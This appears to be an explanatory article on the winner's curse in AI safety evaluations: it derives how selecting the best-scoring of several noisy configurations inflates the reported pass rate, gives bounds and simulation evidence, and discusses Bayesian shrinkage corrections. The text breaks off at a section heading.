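# Winner's curse in selecting configurations by noisy safety evaluations

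## Why the best-scoring configuration looks safer than it is

When a developer tests several versions of an AI system and keeps the one with the best result, that result on average overstates how well that version performs. Every test contains random error that differs from one version to the next, and the top-scoring version has usually benefited from it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs wherever people choose the highest of several noisy measurements and then report that measurement, even if no one makes a mistake or acts in bad faith.

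In a safety evaluation, a developer compares configurations, each a complete setup of a system that could be deployed. Configurations can differ in the prompt that instructs the model, the decoding settings that control how it samples words, the thresholds of any filters, the training hyperparameters, or the checkpoint (a saved state of the model from training). The developer tests each configuration on the same kind of items, typically requests that the system should refuse or handle with care, and a human or machine judge marks each response acceptable or not. The configuration's safety score is its pass rate, the share of responses marked acceptable, so a higher score indicates a safer configuration. The failure rate is one minus the score. The developer then deploys the configuration with the highest score and publishes that score as a description of how safe the system is.

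### The score and its errors

The usual model of such a measurement is

y = f(x) + ε

where x is a configuration, y its safety score, f(x) its true score and ε the error. The true score is the pass rate the configuration would have over every item the evaluation stands for and every response the model might give, with correct verdicts throughout. No finite evaluation shows it exactly. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draw a similar line. In ExecutiveGov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on one fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

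Part of ε comes from which items were drawn. On another 200 equally good items, this configuration would have gotten a few more or a few fewer wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population", and most later statistical work on language-model testing makes the same assumption.

The model's response to a given item is also partly random, because a language model samples its words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested refusals in models of 7 to 12 billion parameters under different random seeds. On average, the refusal decision flipped between runs at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0, where temperature controls how random the sampling is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks and found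 that noise from this randomness in responses typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions.

Then the judge has to decide. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the non-profit MLCommons. About 94% of the items counted as safe, and the trouble sat in the borderline remainder. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, and disagreements between judges over particular items another 16.7%. (A judge that is too lenient toward every configuration is a separate problem, since no amount of averaging removes it.)

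Finally, two training runs of the same recipe that differ only in random seed produce models that behave differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training rather than safety, repeated one recipe with new seeds and found that the spread between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark. The effect of the tested run's seed counts as error, and so belongs in ε, if the developer plans to retrain the recipe before release. If the developer releases the tested checkpoint itself, that effect is part of the checkpoint's true score because it will also be present in deployment.

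For a pass rate the typical size of the error has a simple formula. With n independent items, one response to each and a true pass rate p, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In practice the developer does not know p and uses the measured rate instead. For pass-or-fail scores with one response per item, the formula covers both item luck and response luck, because their variances always sum to p(1 − p). It leaves out variation from the choice of judge and the training run. It also treats the items as unrelated, but a safety suite that contains ten wordings of one dangerous request has fewer independent items than its length suggests. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the ordinary standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than one that also counted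 judges and prompts. The formula is therefore best read as a lower limit on the noise, and the example below, which uses only this formula, is a mild case.

### Twenty equal configurations

Suppose a developer has twenty configurations, each with a true score of exactly 95%. The developer tests each one on 200 items, and the measurement errors in the twenty scores are independent. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so each configuration should fail 10 items, give or take three.

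The best of the twenty fails 4.7 on average. It therefore shows a failure rate of about 2.4% when the truth is 5%.

The number of failures for one configuration follows a binomial distribution. The lowest of the twenty counts exceeds k only if all twenty do, so the chance of this is the chance that a single count exceeds k, raised to the twentieth power. Adding up these chances over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected lowest count, 4.72. A normal approximation is quicker but a little off. The lowest of twenty normal draws is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, here 2.9 points, which would put the winner's measured failure rate at 2.1%. The binomial figure is less extreme because failure counts are skewed, with a shorter tail below ten than above it.

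If the developer runs the winning configuration on 200 fresh items, it will fail ten on average, about twice as many as before, even though the system has not changed. A team that did not expect this increase might well spend a week looking for a regression that does not exist.

It can seem odd that twenty unbiased scores should produce a biased one. Take configuration 7, picked before any testing. Its error averages zero over repeated evaluations, and its score is an honest estimate. "The winner", however, is not a fixed configuration. It is configuration 7 only in those repetitions where configuration 7 came first, and those are mostly repetitions where its error was positive. In symbols, the average error of the winner is

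E[ε of winner] = Σ P(j wins) × E[ε of j, given that j wins]

and with independent errors every conditional average on the right is positive, although every unconditional one is zero. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, make the point about medical and policy trials: researchers are likelier to pick a treatment when the experiment has overestimated it, and so follow-up trials disappoint. The scores of the nineteen losers err slightly the other way. In the example they average just under 94.9%, which brings the mean of all twenty back to 95%.

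An error bar does not make the winner's score reliable. A winner with five failures has a score of 97.5%, a standard error of 1.1 points by the usual formula, and a 95% confidence interval from 95.3% to 99.7%. The true score lies outside that interval. The developer should expect a result at least this good, since the best of twenty configurations has five or fewer failures about 72% of the time. The interval therefore excludes the true score in roughly 72% of repetitions, instead of the nominal 5%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of public language model rankings, describes this as a selection effect that "no single-model standard error can capture".

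The example assumes that the configurations' errors are independent, which is unfavourable to the developer. When all configurations are tested on the same items, their errors partly rise and fall together, so the winner benefits less from luck.

### Selection bias and regret

Selection bias is the error in the winner's reported score, meaning its measured score minus its true score. The winner's curse is the positive average of this error. Selection bias is easily confused with regret, which is the best available true score minus the true score of the chosen configuration. Regret measures how far the system that users get falls short of the best one available.

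Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect them by an identity. Write y for the winner's score, f for its true score and f* for the best true score on offer. Then

y − f = (y − f*) + (f* − f)

The left side is selection bias. The middle term is how far the published score exceeds the best true score among the configurations, and the last bracket is regret. Some authors also call the middle term the winner's curse, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

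In the example of twenty equal configurations, regret is always zero because no configuration is better than the one the developer picks, but selection bias still averages 2.6 points. Conversely, a developer who picks a configuration at random before looking at the scores has no selection bias on average but will often pick a poor configuration, so a small selection bias is not evidence of a good choice.

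Measured cases fall between these extremes, usually with more bias than regret. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, built eight configurations from one 7-billion-parameter model by varying the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. They then simulated choosing the best one from 64 shared test items, thousands of times. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, the published score exceeded the best true score by 3.1 points and regret was 0.4, which by the identity makes selection bias 3.5 points. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, selection bias was about 2.1 points and regret 0.9. These are capability tests, but the arithmetic is the same for pass rates in safety evaluations. Regret tends to be small because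 noise mostly reverses the order of configurations that are nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one lowers true performance only slightly. Luck also has the most influence on which score comes out highest when configurations are nearly equal.

Deploying the top scorer, as is usual, may therefore be a sensible decision. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that the optimiser is not making bad decisions, but the naive estimate of their value is too optimistic.

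### Where the idea comes from

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the term to three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who in 1971 tried to explain why companies were earning so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Several firms bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate. The estimates are right on average, but the firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, so the winner tends to be the firm that overestimated the oil. In the harsher form of the curse, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, which can happen even when the purchase is profitable. The milder form is the one that applies to evaluation scores.

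In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one prize. Harrison and March (1984), writing on organisations, instead considered a single decision maker who compares many options, and called the resulting disappointment postdecision surprise. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this version its current name and standard statement. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment because of the selection itself, even if all the estimates are unbiased.

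In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options are each measured with an error of standard deviation one. When the options are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With a gap of one standard error between the options, the decision maker picks the right one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, or about 0.8 points in the units of the safety example. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrected the original paper's figures for unequal options. The original figure was 0.22.

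Work on language models has mostly gone back to the older name, the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues call the effect the leaderboard winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces the same formula both to Smith and Winkler and to Harrison and March. Messing cites a well-known case of the practice itself. Singh and colleagues found that, before the launch of Meta's Llama 4, 27 private variants of it had competed on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and that only the top variant's score became public.

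### Why safety scores are sensitive to it

An inflated top score does more harm in safety evaluation than in the many uses of benchmarks where mainly the ranking matters, because people act on the safety score itself. Messing lists model deployment and safety standards first among the things that evaluations of language models drive. A developer may compare the score with a release threshold, or use it to estimate how many harmful responses a system will give once deployed.

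The error is also large relative to the failure rate, even though it is small relative to the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 95% and the evaluation overstates it by 2.6 points, the measured failure rate is 2.4%, less than half the true 5%. Over a million requests resembling the test items, the developer would expect about 24,000 failures and get 50,000.

The problem is worse when release depends on a threshold. Suppose the developer can release a configuration if its measured failure rate is 3% or less, which is at most six failures in 200. A configuration with a true failure rate of 5% passes this test about 12% of the time, so the rule stops most such configurations when each is tested alone. If the developer tests twenty of these configurations and submits the best-scoring one, it passes about 93% of the time.

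Testing only one configuration reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because passing a threshold is also a form of selection. In the same example, a single configuration that passes shows 5.2 failures on average, a rate of 2.6%, although its true rate is 5%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works out a similar case for a change that makes a model worse by one standard error. The measured effect is right on average, but when the change looks like an improvement and the developer accepts it, the measurement is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard errors.

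## How large the selection bias is

In the example of twenty equal configurations and 200 items, the selection bias was 2.6 percentage points. The bias grows with the noise in each score and the number of configurations compared. It shrinks when the configurations' true scores differ and when their errors are positively correlated.

### Equal configurations

Take K configurations with the same true score f, whose errors are independent and normal with standard error SE. Each measured score is then f + SE × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the winner is the configuration with the largest Z. On average its score exceeds f by

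selection bias = SE × κ_K, where κ_K = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

The factor κ_K (kappa) is the expected value of the largest of K independent standard normal draws, so it depends only on K. For K = 2 it can be derived by hand. The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal draws, the mean averages zero and the distance averages 2/√π, so κ₂ = 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger K, let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw lies below z and φ(z) the normal density. All K draws lie below z with probability Φ(z)^K, so the largest draw has density K Φ(z)^(K−1) φ(z), and κ_K is the mean of that density. Numerical integration gives the values below. The last two columns apply them to configurations with a true score of 95% on 200 items (SE = 1.54 points), first with normal errors and then with the exact binomial distribution of failures.

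| K | κ_K | √(2 ln K) | Bias, normal errors (points) | Bias, exact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 2.88 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.86 | 3.39 |

Many texts replace κ_K with √(2 ln K), which is easy to compute but, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out, accurate only for large K. It is really an upper limit. For any positive t,

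exp(t κ_K) ≤ E[exp(t max Z)] ≤ K exp(t²/2)

and taking logarithms gives κ_K ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln K). The second inequality adds up all K terms although only the largest one matters, and this makes the limit loose. For two configurations √(2 ln K) is more than double the right value. For twenty it is 31% too high, and for a thousand still about 15%.

The number of test items matters more than the number of configurations. Going from 20 configurations to 100 adds about one percentage point to the normal figure, whereas cutting the test from 200 items to 50 doubles it, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) examines how the bias builds up item by item. Measured in items rather than percentages,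 the winner's surplus from luck grows with the square root of the test length, so half of the surplus at 200 items is already present after 50. A developer who drops most configurations after a short first round is therefore selecting when luck affects the scores most.

### Real differences and shared luck

For a given amount of noise, the selection bias is largest when all configurations have the same true score. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K configurations, and when true scores are equal, the winner always has that largest error. When true scores differ, a configuration with a smaller error can win because its true score is higher. De la Pena and colleagues prove that differences in true scores can also reduce, but never increase, the published score's excess over the best true score.

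For two configurations whose true scores lie d apart, with independent normal errors, the bias is

(SE/√π) × exp(−d²/(4 SE²))

When the better-scoring of two configurations is selected and each score has a standard error of 1.54 points, the expected selection bias is 0.87 points if their true scores are equal, 0.34 if they are 3 points apart and 0.06 if they are 5 apart. The bias shrinks as the gap grows because a clearly better configuration nearly always wins, whatever the noise in its score.

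For many configurations, suppose that the true scores are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation s. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + SE²), and the winner stands κ_K times that above the group's average. A share s²/(s² + SE²) of this lead is real. The remainder is luck, which makes the bias

κ_K × SE²/√(s² + SE²)

If the true values of twenty configurations vary as much as the noise (s = SE), the normal figure falls from 2.9 points to 2.0. If they vary twice as much, it falls to 1.3. Shrinkage, the correction covered in the next section, is based on the same share.

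In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang test this formula. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, chose the best of four rewrites on a small set of items, and then remeasured its lead over the average rewrite on other items. When the small set had 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the task and model. The formula predicted the real share with an average error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because very bad rewrites widen the spread of true scores without setting the top ones further apart.

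Luck that all configurations share works differently. Split each error into a common part c and a part η that belongs to one configuration:

y = f(x) + c + η

If the 200 items happen to be easy, the shared error c is positive for all twenty configurations. It shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which configuration wins, and because it averages zero over fresh item sets, it adds nothing to the bias. The bias comes only from η, the error specific to each configuration. When the errors of any two configurations have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of η is SE × √(1 − ρ), and the bias shrinks by the same factor, √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias in the example, from 2.9 to 1.4 points. The winner's published score still contains c as ordinary error, so its error bar has to allow for c as well.

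Prompts for one model can overlap a great deal. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimated that pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts for classifying short texts each behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts written by a language model overlapped far more than handwritten ones. Yet with 100 prompts and 100 items, the bias on one task reached 8.8 points. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate, because 3.5 independent draws on 100 items should give a bias of less than 5 points even at a pass rate of 50%, where the noise is largest. The estimate is good evidence of heavy overlap, but a developer should hesitate to use it as K in the formula.

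### Limits that hold for any noise

All of these formulas rest on normal errors. Viakhirev and colleagues worked out how bad things can get without that assumption. Let V be the sum of the K error variances, so that √V = SE × √K when all the standard errors are equal. Their limits have the form

E[largest error] ≤ c × √V

with a constant c (unrelated to the common error above) that depends on how the errors are linked. Each constant is sharp, which means that some pattern of noise reaches the limit exactly and no smaller constant would be safe.

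The limit applies to selection bias because the winner's error is at most the largest error. It also applies to regret, which is the true gap between the winner and the truly best configuration. Because the winner scored at least as high, this gap can be no larger than the winner's error minus the best configuration's error. The best configuration's error averages zero, so the average regret is at most the winner's average error.

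| What the developer can assume about the errors | Constant c | Limit for twenty configurations at 95% on 200 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √((K−1)/K) | 6.72 |
| No two are negatively correlated | (K−1)/K | 6.55 |
| Independent | √((K−1)/(2K)) | 4.75 |
| Independent and identically distributed | (K−1)/√(K(2K−1)) | 4.69 |
| For comparison: independent and normal | | 2.88 |

Without any assumptions about the noise, the selection bias is largest when, in every evaluation, one configuration scores much better than its true value by chance and all the others score slightly worse than theirs, with a different configuration getting lucky each time. Aven proved in 1985 that the bias cannot exceed the amount this pattern produces.

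The constant for errors without negative correlation usually applies when all configurations answer the same items, because an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. The worst pattern of errors is again a single lucky configuration, but now with a shared error that moves all scores equally. The shared error adds to V but gives the winner no advantage, so the constant is slightly lower.

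Errors are independent when each configuration is tested on its own items. The worst case then has one noiseless configuration, which acts as a floor, and others that each have a small chance of a large overestimate. Viakhirev and colleagues were the first to prove the constant for independent errors and the one for errors without negative correlation, and a computer has checked all their proofs.

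If the errors also all have the same distribution, the constant is a little smaller, as statisticians showed in 1954, but the difference is negligible at K = 20. Pass rates do not quite meet this condition, because a configuration with a 90% pass rate has noisier scores than one with 98%.

A developer can compute these limits from the scores it already has. The limits are guaranteed to hold, but they predict the actual bias poorly. For independent errors, the limit is 19% above the value for normal errors at K = 4 and 65% above it at K = 20. Shared items have a higher limit in the table than separate ones because the limit is measured against V, which includes the swing common to all configurations, not because shared items are riskier.

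### Shared against separate items

Viakhirev and colleagues tested this on 448 simulated selection pipelines. The language-model pipelines used the eight settings of one 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, on four benchmarks. The rest used small classifiers that recognised handwritten digits, breast tumours or types of wine, with sixteen classifiers per dataset. One additional pool contained sixteen copies of a single classifier that differed only in random seed. The pipelines varied in pool, number of candidates and budget, which ranged from 16 to 1,024 items. For each pipeline, the researchers drew items at random and picked the top scorer 20,000 times. In some pipelines all candidates answered the same items, and in others the researchers split the budget and drew separate items for each candidate.

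The paper reports "optimism", which is the published score minus the best true score among the candidates. Selection bias is optimism plus regret, by the identity of Berman and colleagues. For MMLU-Pro with 64 shared items, optimism was 3.09 points and regret 0.44, which gives the 3.5 points mentioned earlier. When each of the eight settings had eight items of its own, optimism was 18.87 points and regret 2.54, so the bias was 21.41. The table gives the same conversion for all four benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems and ARC-Challenge of school science questions.

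| Benchmark | Bias, 64 shared items | Regret | Bias, 8 separate items each | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.53 | 0.44 | 21.41 | 2.54 |
| GSM8K | 1.57 | 0.48 | 7.32 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.17 | 0.42 | 8.48 | 0.30 |
| MATH-500 | 2.11 | 0.92 | 15.10 | 1.39 |

On MMLU-Pro, using separate items for each setting instead of shared ones multiplied the bias by six. Scoring each setting on eight items instead of 64 raises the standard error by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The remaining factor of about two arises because the settings no longer share the luck of the item draw, which would cancel when they are compared, and because the real differences between settings are smaller relative to the noise. In every pipeline where the simulation was precise enough to tell, separate items gave more bias than shared items, with a median ratio of 4.85.

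This comparison holds the number of items fixed, but not the number of responses. Eight settings produce 512 responses if they share 64 items, but only 64 if each has eight items of its own. The comparison is appropriate when items are expensive, as expert-written dangerous requests are. If items are plentiful and running the model is the main cost, a developer could give each setting its own 64 items and still collect 512 responses. Sharing would still be better because luck common to all settings cancels, but by much less than a factor of six.

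The theoretical limits held in every pipeline. The average largest error was typically 75% of the limit with separate items and 37% with shared items, as expected if candidates share much of the noise. In the pool of sixteen wine classifiers, two candidates had negatively correlated scores, so the limit that assumes no negative correlation did not apply there. A developer should check the correlations before relying on that limit.

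In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the same benchmark. They found that reporting the winner's own score could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt.

### Pass rates near 100%

Safety scores are often close to 100%, where the normal formula usually overestimates the bias. Viakhirev and colleagues compared their measurements with a normal model that had the same variances and correlations. In the median pipeline, the measured optimism was 0.89 times the normal prediction. This ratio was 0.60 with 16 items in total and 0.96 with 1,024. The errors were largest in three classifier pools where all eight candidates were more than 95% accurate. With eight separate items per candidate, the normal model predicted 7.6 to 7.9 points of optimism, while the simulation gave 2.1 to 2.4.

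The normal formula overestimates the bias here because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose eight configurations each have a true score of 97% and are each tested on a separate set of eight items. Each has a 78% chance of a perfect score, so at least one practically always gets one. The bias is then 3 points, the most it can be, since the true failure rate is 3%. The normal formula multiplies the standard error of 6.0 points by 1.42, which gives a bias of 8.6 points and an impossible winning score of 105.6%.

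Longer tests reduce the bias, but not enough at the low failure rates developers hope for. If twenty configurations each have a true score of 99% and are tested independently on 200 items, the best of them shows no failures in 94% of repetitions, and the bias averages 0.97 points. The normal formula gives 1.31 points, again more than is possible, since a score can exceed 99% by at most 1 point. The 0.97-point bias is smaller than the 2.6 points at a true score of 95%, but it means that the selected configuration's measured failure rate averages 0.03% when its true rate is 1%.

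*Membrane* (2026), a study of filters that protect AI agents from harmful requests, warns that when a filter lets through none of 320 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still extends to 1.2%. That interval assumes the filter was chosen before testing. If twenty independently tested filters each truly let through 1.3% of harmful prompts, a given one would show zero failures in 320 about 1.5% of the time, but the best of the twenty would do so about 26% of the time.

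The normal model usually overestimates the optimism, but in 24 of the 444 pipelines that allowed a clear comparison, the measured optimism exceeded the prediction by a factor of up to 1.5. These errors were largest with the biggest budgets and extreme pass rates, where the skew of the scores matters more than the cap at 100%.

### Evidence from safety tests

The figures from Viakhirev and colleagues come from capability benchmarks and small classifiers, and all the language-model settings belong to one fairly small model. They scored each candidate only once on every item and treated the average as its true score. The draw of items is therefore the only source of chance variation in their simulations, which leave out variation from fresh responses, retraining and judge errors.

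These omissions probably make the bias look too small. Random variation in responses and training affects each configuration separately, so it does not cancel when all configurations share the same items. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) measured safety rates for six language models under an automated jailbreak attack, using 100 prompts and five random seeds. The standard deviation between seeds reached 4.8 points, which is as large as the sampling error the usual formula would give at a pass rate of about 64%. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, two training runs of the same configuration differed by eight points on one measure of harm. This is weak evidence about retraining alone, because some of the study's other measures used only ten prompts and the responses were also random. If retraining added a spread as large as the sampling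 error, the normal figure in the running example would rise from 2.9 to about 4 points.

No published study appears to have measured selection bias in points on a safety benchmark, with repeated selection and a known true score. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest. The researchers optimised safety instructions for a 1-billion-parameter model, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They kept every version of the instruction that made the model comply with fewer harmful prompts and refuse fewer harmless ones than the original did. They then tested these versions on 100 fresh pairs. Of the 65 versions with a readable addition to the instruction, only 31 were still better than the original on both measures. Of the 11 versions from two other optimisation methods, 10 were still better on both.

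Selection on noisy scores would produce such a drop, especially since the strongest improvements were only about 3 to 4 points, close to the standard error of a single score on 100 prompts. But the readable additions may also have brought smaller real gains. Many of the 65 versions also came from the same optimisation runs, so they are not 65 independent trials. The count doesn't measure how far the scores fell either, since a version whose advantage shrank from 4 points to 0.1 would still count as a success.

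*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for a classifier trained to detect jailbreaks and other harmful text. On each of five tests, it compares the checkpoint that scored highest on that test with the one chosen using separate validation data. The gap was between 0 and 0.008 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed detections and false alarms. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, so chance affects their scores similarly and mostly cancels in the comparison. The gap may be larger when a developer compares very different prompts and filters.

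## Correcting scores with the posterior mean

A developer who knows how much of a winner's lead is usually luck can subtract that part before using the score. This correction, called shrinkage, moves a noisy score toward the group's typical score, and moves noisier scores further.

### Shrinking a single score

As in the previous section, let the true scores be independent and normal with standard deviation s, now around a group mean m, and let each measured score y have an independent normal error with standard error SE. The distribution of true scores is the prior, which describes what the developer knows about a configuration before testing it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of a true score f by the density of the measured score given f. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the result is

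−(f − m)²/(2s²) − (y − f)²/(2 SE²)

This is quadratic in f, so the distribution of f after the test (the posterior) is also normal, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

posterior mean = m + B(y − m), where B = s²/(s² + SE²)

The posterior variance is B × SE², where B is the shrinkage factor from the previous section, which gave the share of the winner's lead that is real. If the configurations differ a lot and the test is precise, B is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the score. If they barely differ, B is close to 0 and the best estimate for every configuration is close to the group mean.

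In the running example, suppose the twenty configurations' true scores have a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of s = 1 point. With 200 items, the standard error is 1.54 points, so B is 0.30. The highest of the twenty measured scores averages 98.4%, and the posterior mean for that configuration averages 96.0%. The developer therefore sees a failure rate of 1.6% but should expect 4.0%. The posterior standard deviation is 0.84 points, which gives a 95% interval for the winner of about 94.4% to 97.7%.

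Pass rates are counts, and for counts the same correction has a form that is easier to picture. A beta distribution, the standard prior for a proportion, with this mean and spread carries as much information as 474 earlier items with 23.7 failures. The expected failure rate after the test is then

(23.7 + failures)/(474 + 200)

A configuration that passes all 200 items has an expected failure rate of 3.5%. With exact counts instead of the normal approximation, the best of twenty configurations has an average measured score of 98.0% and an average true score of 95.9%.

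When all configurations answer the same items, part of each error is common to the group, and a single factor is no longer enough. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the posterior mean for this case. Let C be the variance of the common error, D the variance of each configuration's own error and ȳ the average of the K scores. Then

posterior mean = m + [s²/(s² + D)] × (y − ȳ) + [s²/(s² + D + KC)] × (ȳ − m)

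If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of 0.75, the first factor in the example is 0.63, so most of the winner's lead over the group is real. The second factor is only 0.03, so if the whole group scores above 95%, the developer should ignore nearly all of the surplus, which most likely comes from an easy set of items. On average, the winner now has a measured score of 97.4% and a true score of 96.5%. The true score is half a point higher than with independent errors because less noise affects the choice.

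### Why the selection rule does not matter

Unlike the raw score, the posterior mean is unbiased for the chosen configuration, whatever rule chose it, if the prior and the noise model are right.

Let Y stand for all the data and let M_j = E[f_j | Y] be the posterior mean of configuration j. A rule J picks one configuration from the data. It might pick the highest score, the highest score among the cheap configurations, or the third from the top. The average error of the chosen configuration's posterior mean is

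E[M_J − f_J] = E[Σ 1{J = j} × (M_j − f_j)]

where 1{J = j} equals 1 if the rule picks j and 0 otherwise. Given Y, the choice and every M_j are fixed, and only the true scores remain uncertain. Averaging over them first replaces f_j with E[f_j | Y], which is M_j, so every term in the sum is zero. The argument fails for raw scores because E[f_j | Y] is not y_j.

The proof requires Y to include everything the choice depended on. A developer who runs each configuration three times and enters only the best run violates this condition, since the best run's error does not average zero.

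The correction also needs the right prior. In the original example, all twenty configurations have a true score of exactly 95%, so the correct posterior mean is 95% for each. If the developer wrongly assumes that the true scores have a spread of 1 point, the posterior mean they calculate for the winner averages 95.8%, and the correction removes only about 1.8 of the 2.6 points of bias.

### Dawid's selection paradox

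The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 how strange this property looks. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes the central statement that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data", so it makes no difference whether someone chose a quantity in advance or after seeing the results. Yet with a vague prior, the Bayesian estimate is almost the same as the ordinary unadjusted estimate, which everyone agrees is wrong after selection, and it is hard to see why nearly the same number should be acceptable when a Bayesian calculates it.

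Dawid answered that the logic is sound and the problem is the prior. García Rasines explains in the lecture notes *Selective Inference* why a vague prior is not neutral here. In the running example, a developer who claims to know little might set the prior's spread to 10 points instead of 1. The shrinkage factor then rises to 0.98, and the correction lowers the winner's 98.4% by less than 0.1 points. Under such a prior, a true score of 98% is not unusual, so there is no reason to suspect luck. A vague prior is usually harmless outside selection problems because the data soon outweigh it, but when the developer looks only at the top score, the whole correction comes from the prior. Dawid made a similar point in a remark added to Senn's blog post *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), writing that the sensitivity of the result to the prior can be "enormously inflated" after selection.

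Senn's 2008 article shows the paradox in a simulation. The treatments came in groups of ten. Their true effects had variance 1 and their measurement errors had variance 4, which makes the shrinkage factor 0.2. Senn compared 500 treatments picked at random with 500 that had the highest result in their group, and fitted a line to each set to predict the true effect from the measured one. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20. Winners had higher measured effects, but at any given measured effect, their true effects were on average no worse than those of randomly picked treatments.

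Senn explains that a fully specified prior amounts to having already seen an enormous number of true effects, so the other nine results add nothing. Few developers know that much about their configurations. If the group mean is uncertain, the other scores become informative. Suppose the winner scores 98.4% and the other nineteen average 93%. A developer who fixes the group mean at 95% still estimates the winner's true score at 96.0%. One who starts with no opinion about the mean, and so uses the average of all twenty scores, estimates it at 94.8%.

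In *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) calculated posterior means for one of Senn's simulated settings, in which half of the variance in true effects was common to each group of ten. A winner with a measured effect of 3.25 has a posterior mean of 0.65 if the calculation uses that result alone, but 0.40 if it also allows for the result being the highest of ten. When the calculation includes all ten results, allowing for selection no longer changes the posterior mean. The losing scores therefore belong in a developer's model, even though no one intends to deploy those configurations.

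Yekutieli raised a different objection in 2012, which García Rasines sets out in the same notes. Whether the posterior mean needs correcting depends on what is repeated until a test passes. Under the earlier rule, which releases a configuration with at most six failures in 200 items, one developer writes a new configuration after each failed test and reports the first one that passes. If that configuration has six failures, its expected failure rate under the beta prior above is 4.4%, the ordinary posterior mean, and no further correction is needed.

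Another developer retests the same configuration on fresh items until it passes, and reports only the last run. The true score stays fixed while the data change, so the correct posterior is the ordinary one divided by the chance of passing at each possible true score. With six failed items in the reported run, the expected failure rate is 5.2%. This is higher than the 5% expected before any test, because a good configuration would probably have passed by a wider margin. If the developer also includes the failed runs in the calculation, the ordinary posterior is correct again.

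García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, state the general rule that the immunity holds only if selection acts on the true values and the data together. The dispute is still open. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, describe Dawid's position as the usual Bayesian one, and list Yekutieli, Harville and themselves among those who have challenged it. Dawid's argument applies in the common case where a developer tests a pool of different configurations once each and keeps every score. But its guarantee holds only on average over many such pools, so a configuration with an unusually low true score that wins by luck will still have a posterior mean that is too high.

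### Estimating the prior from the scores

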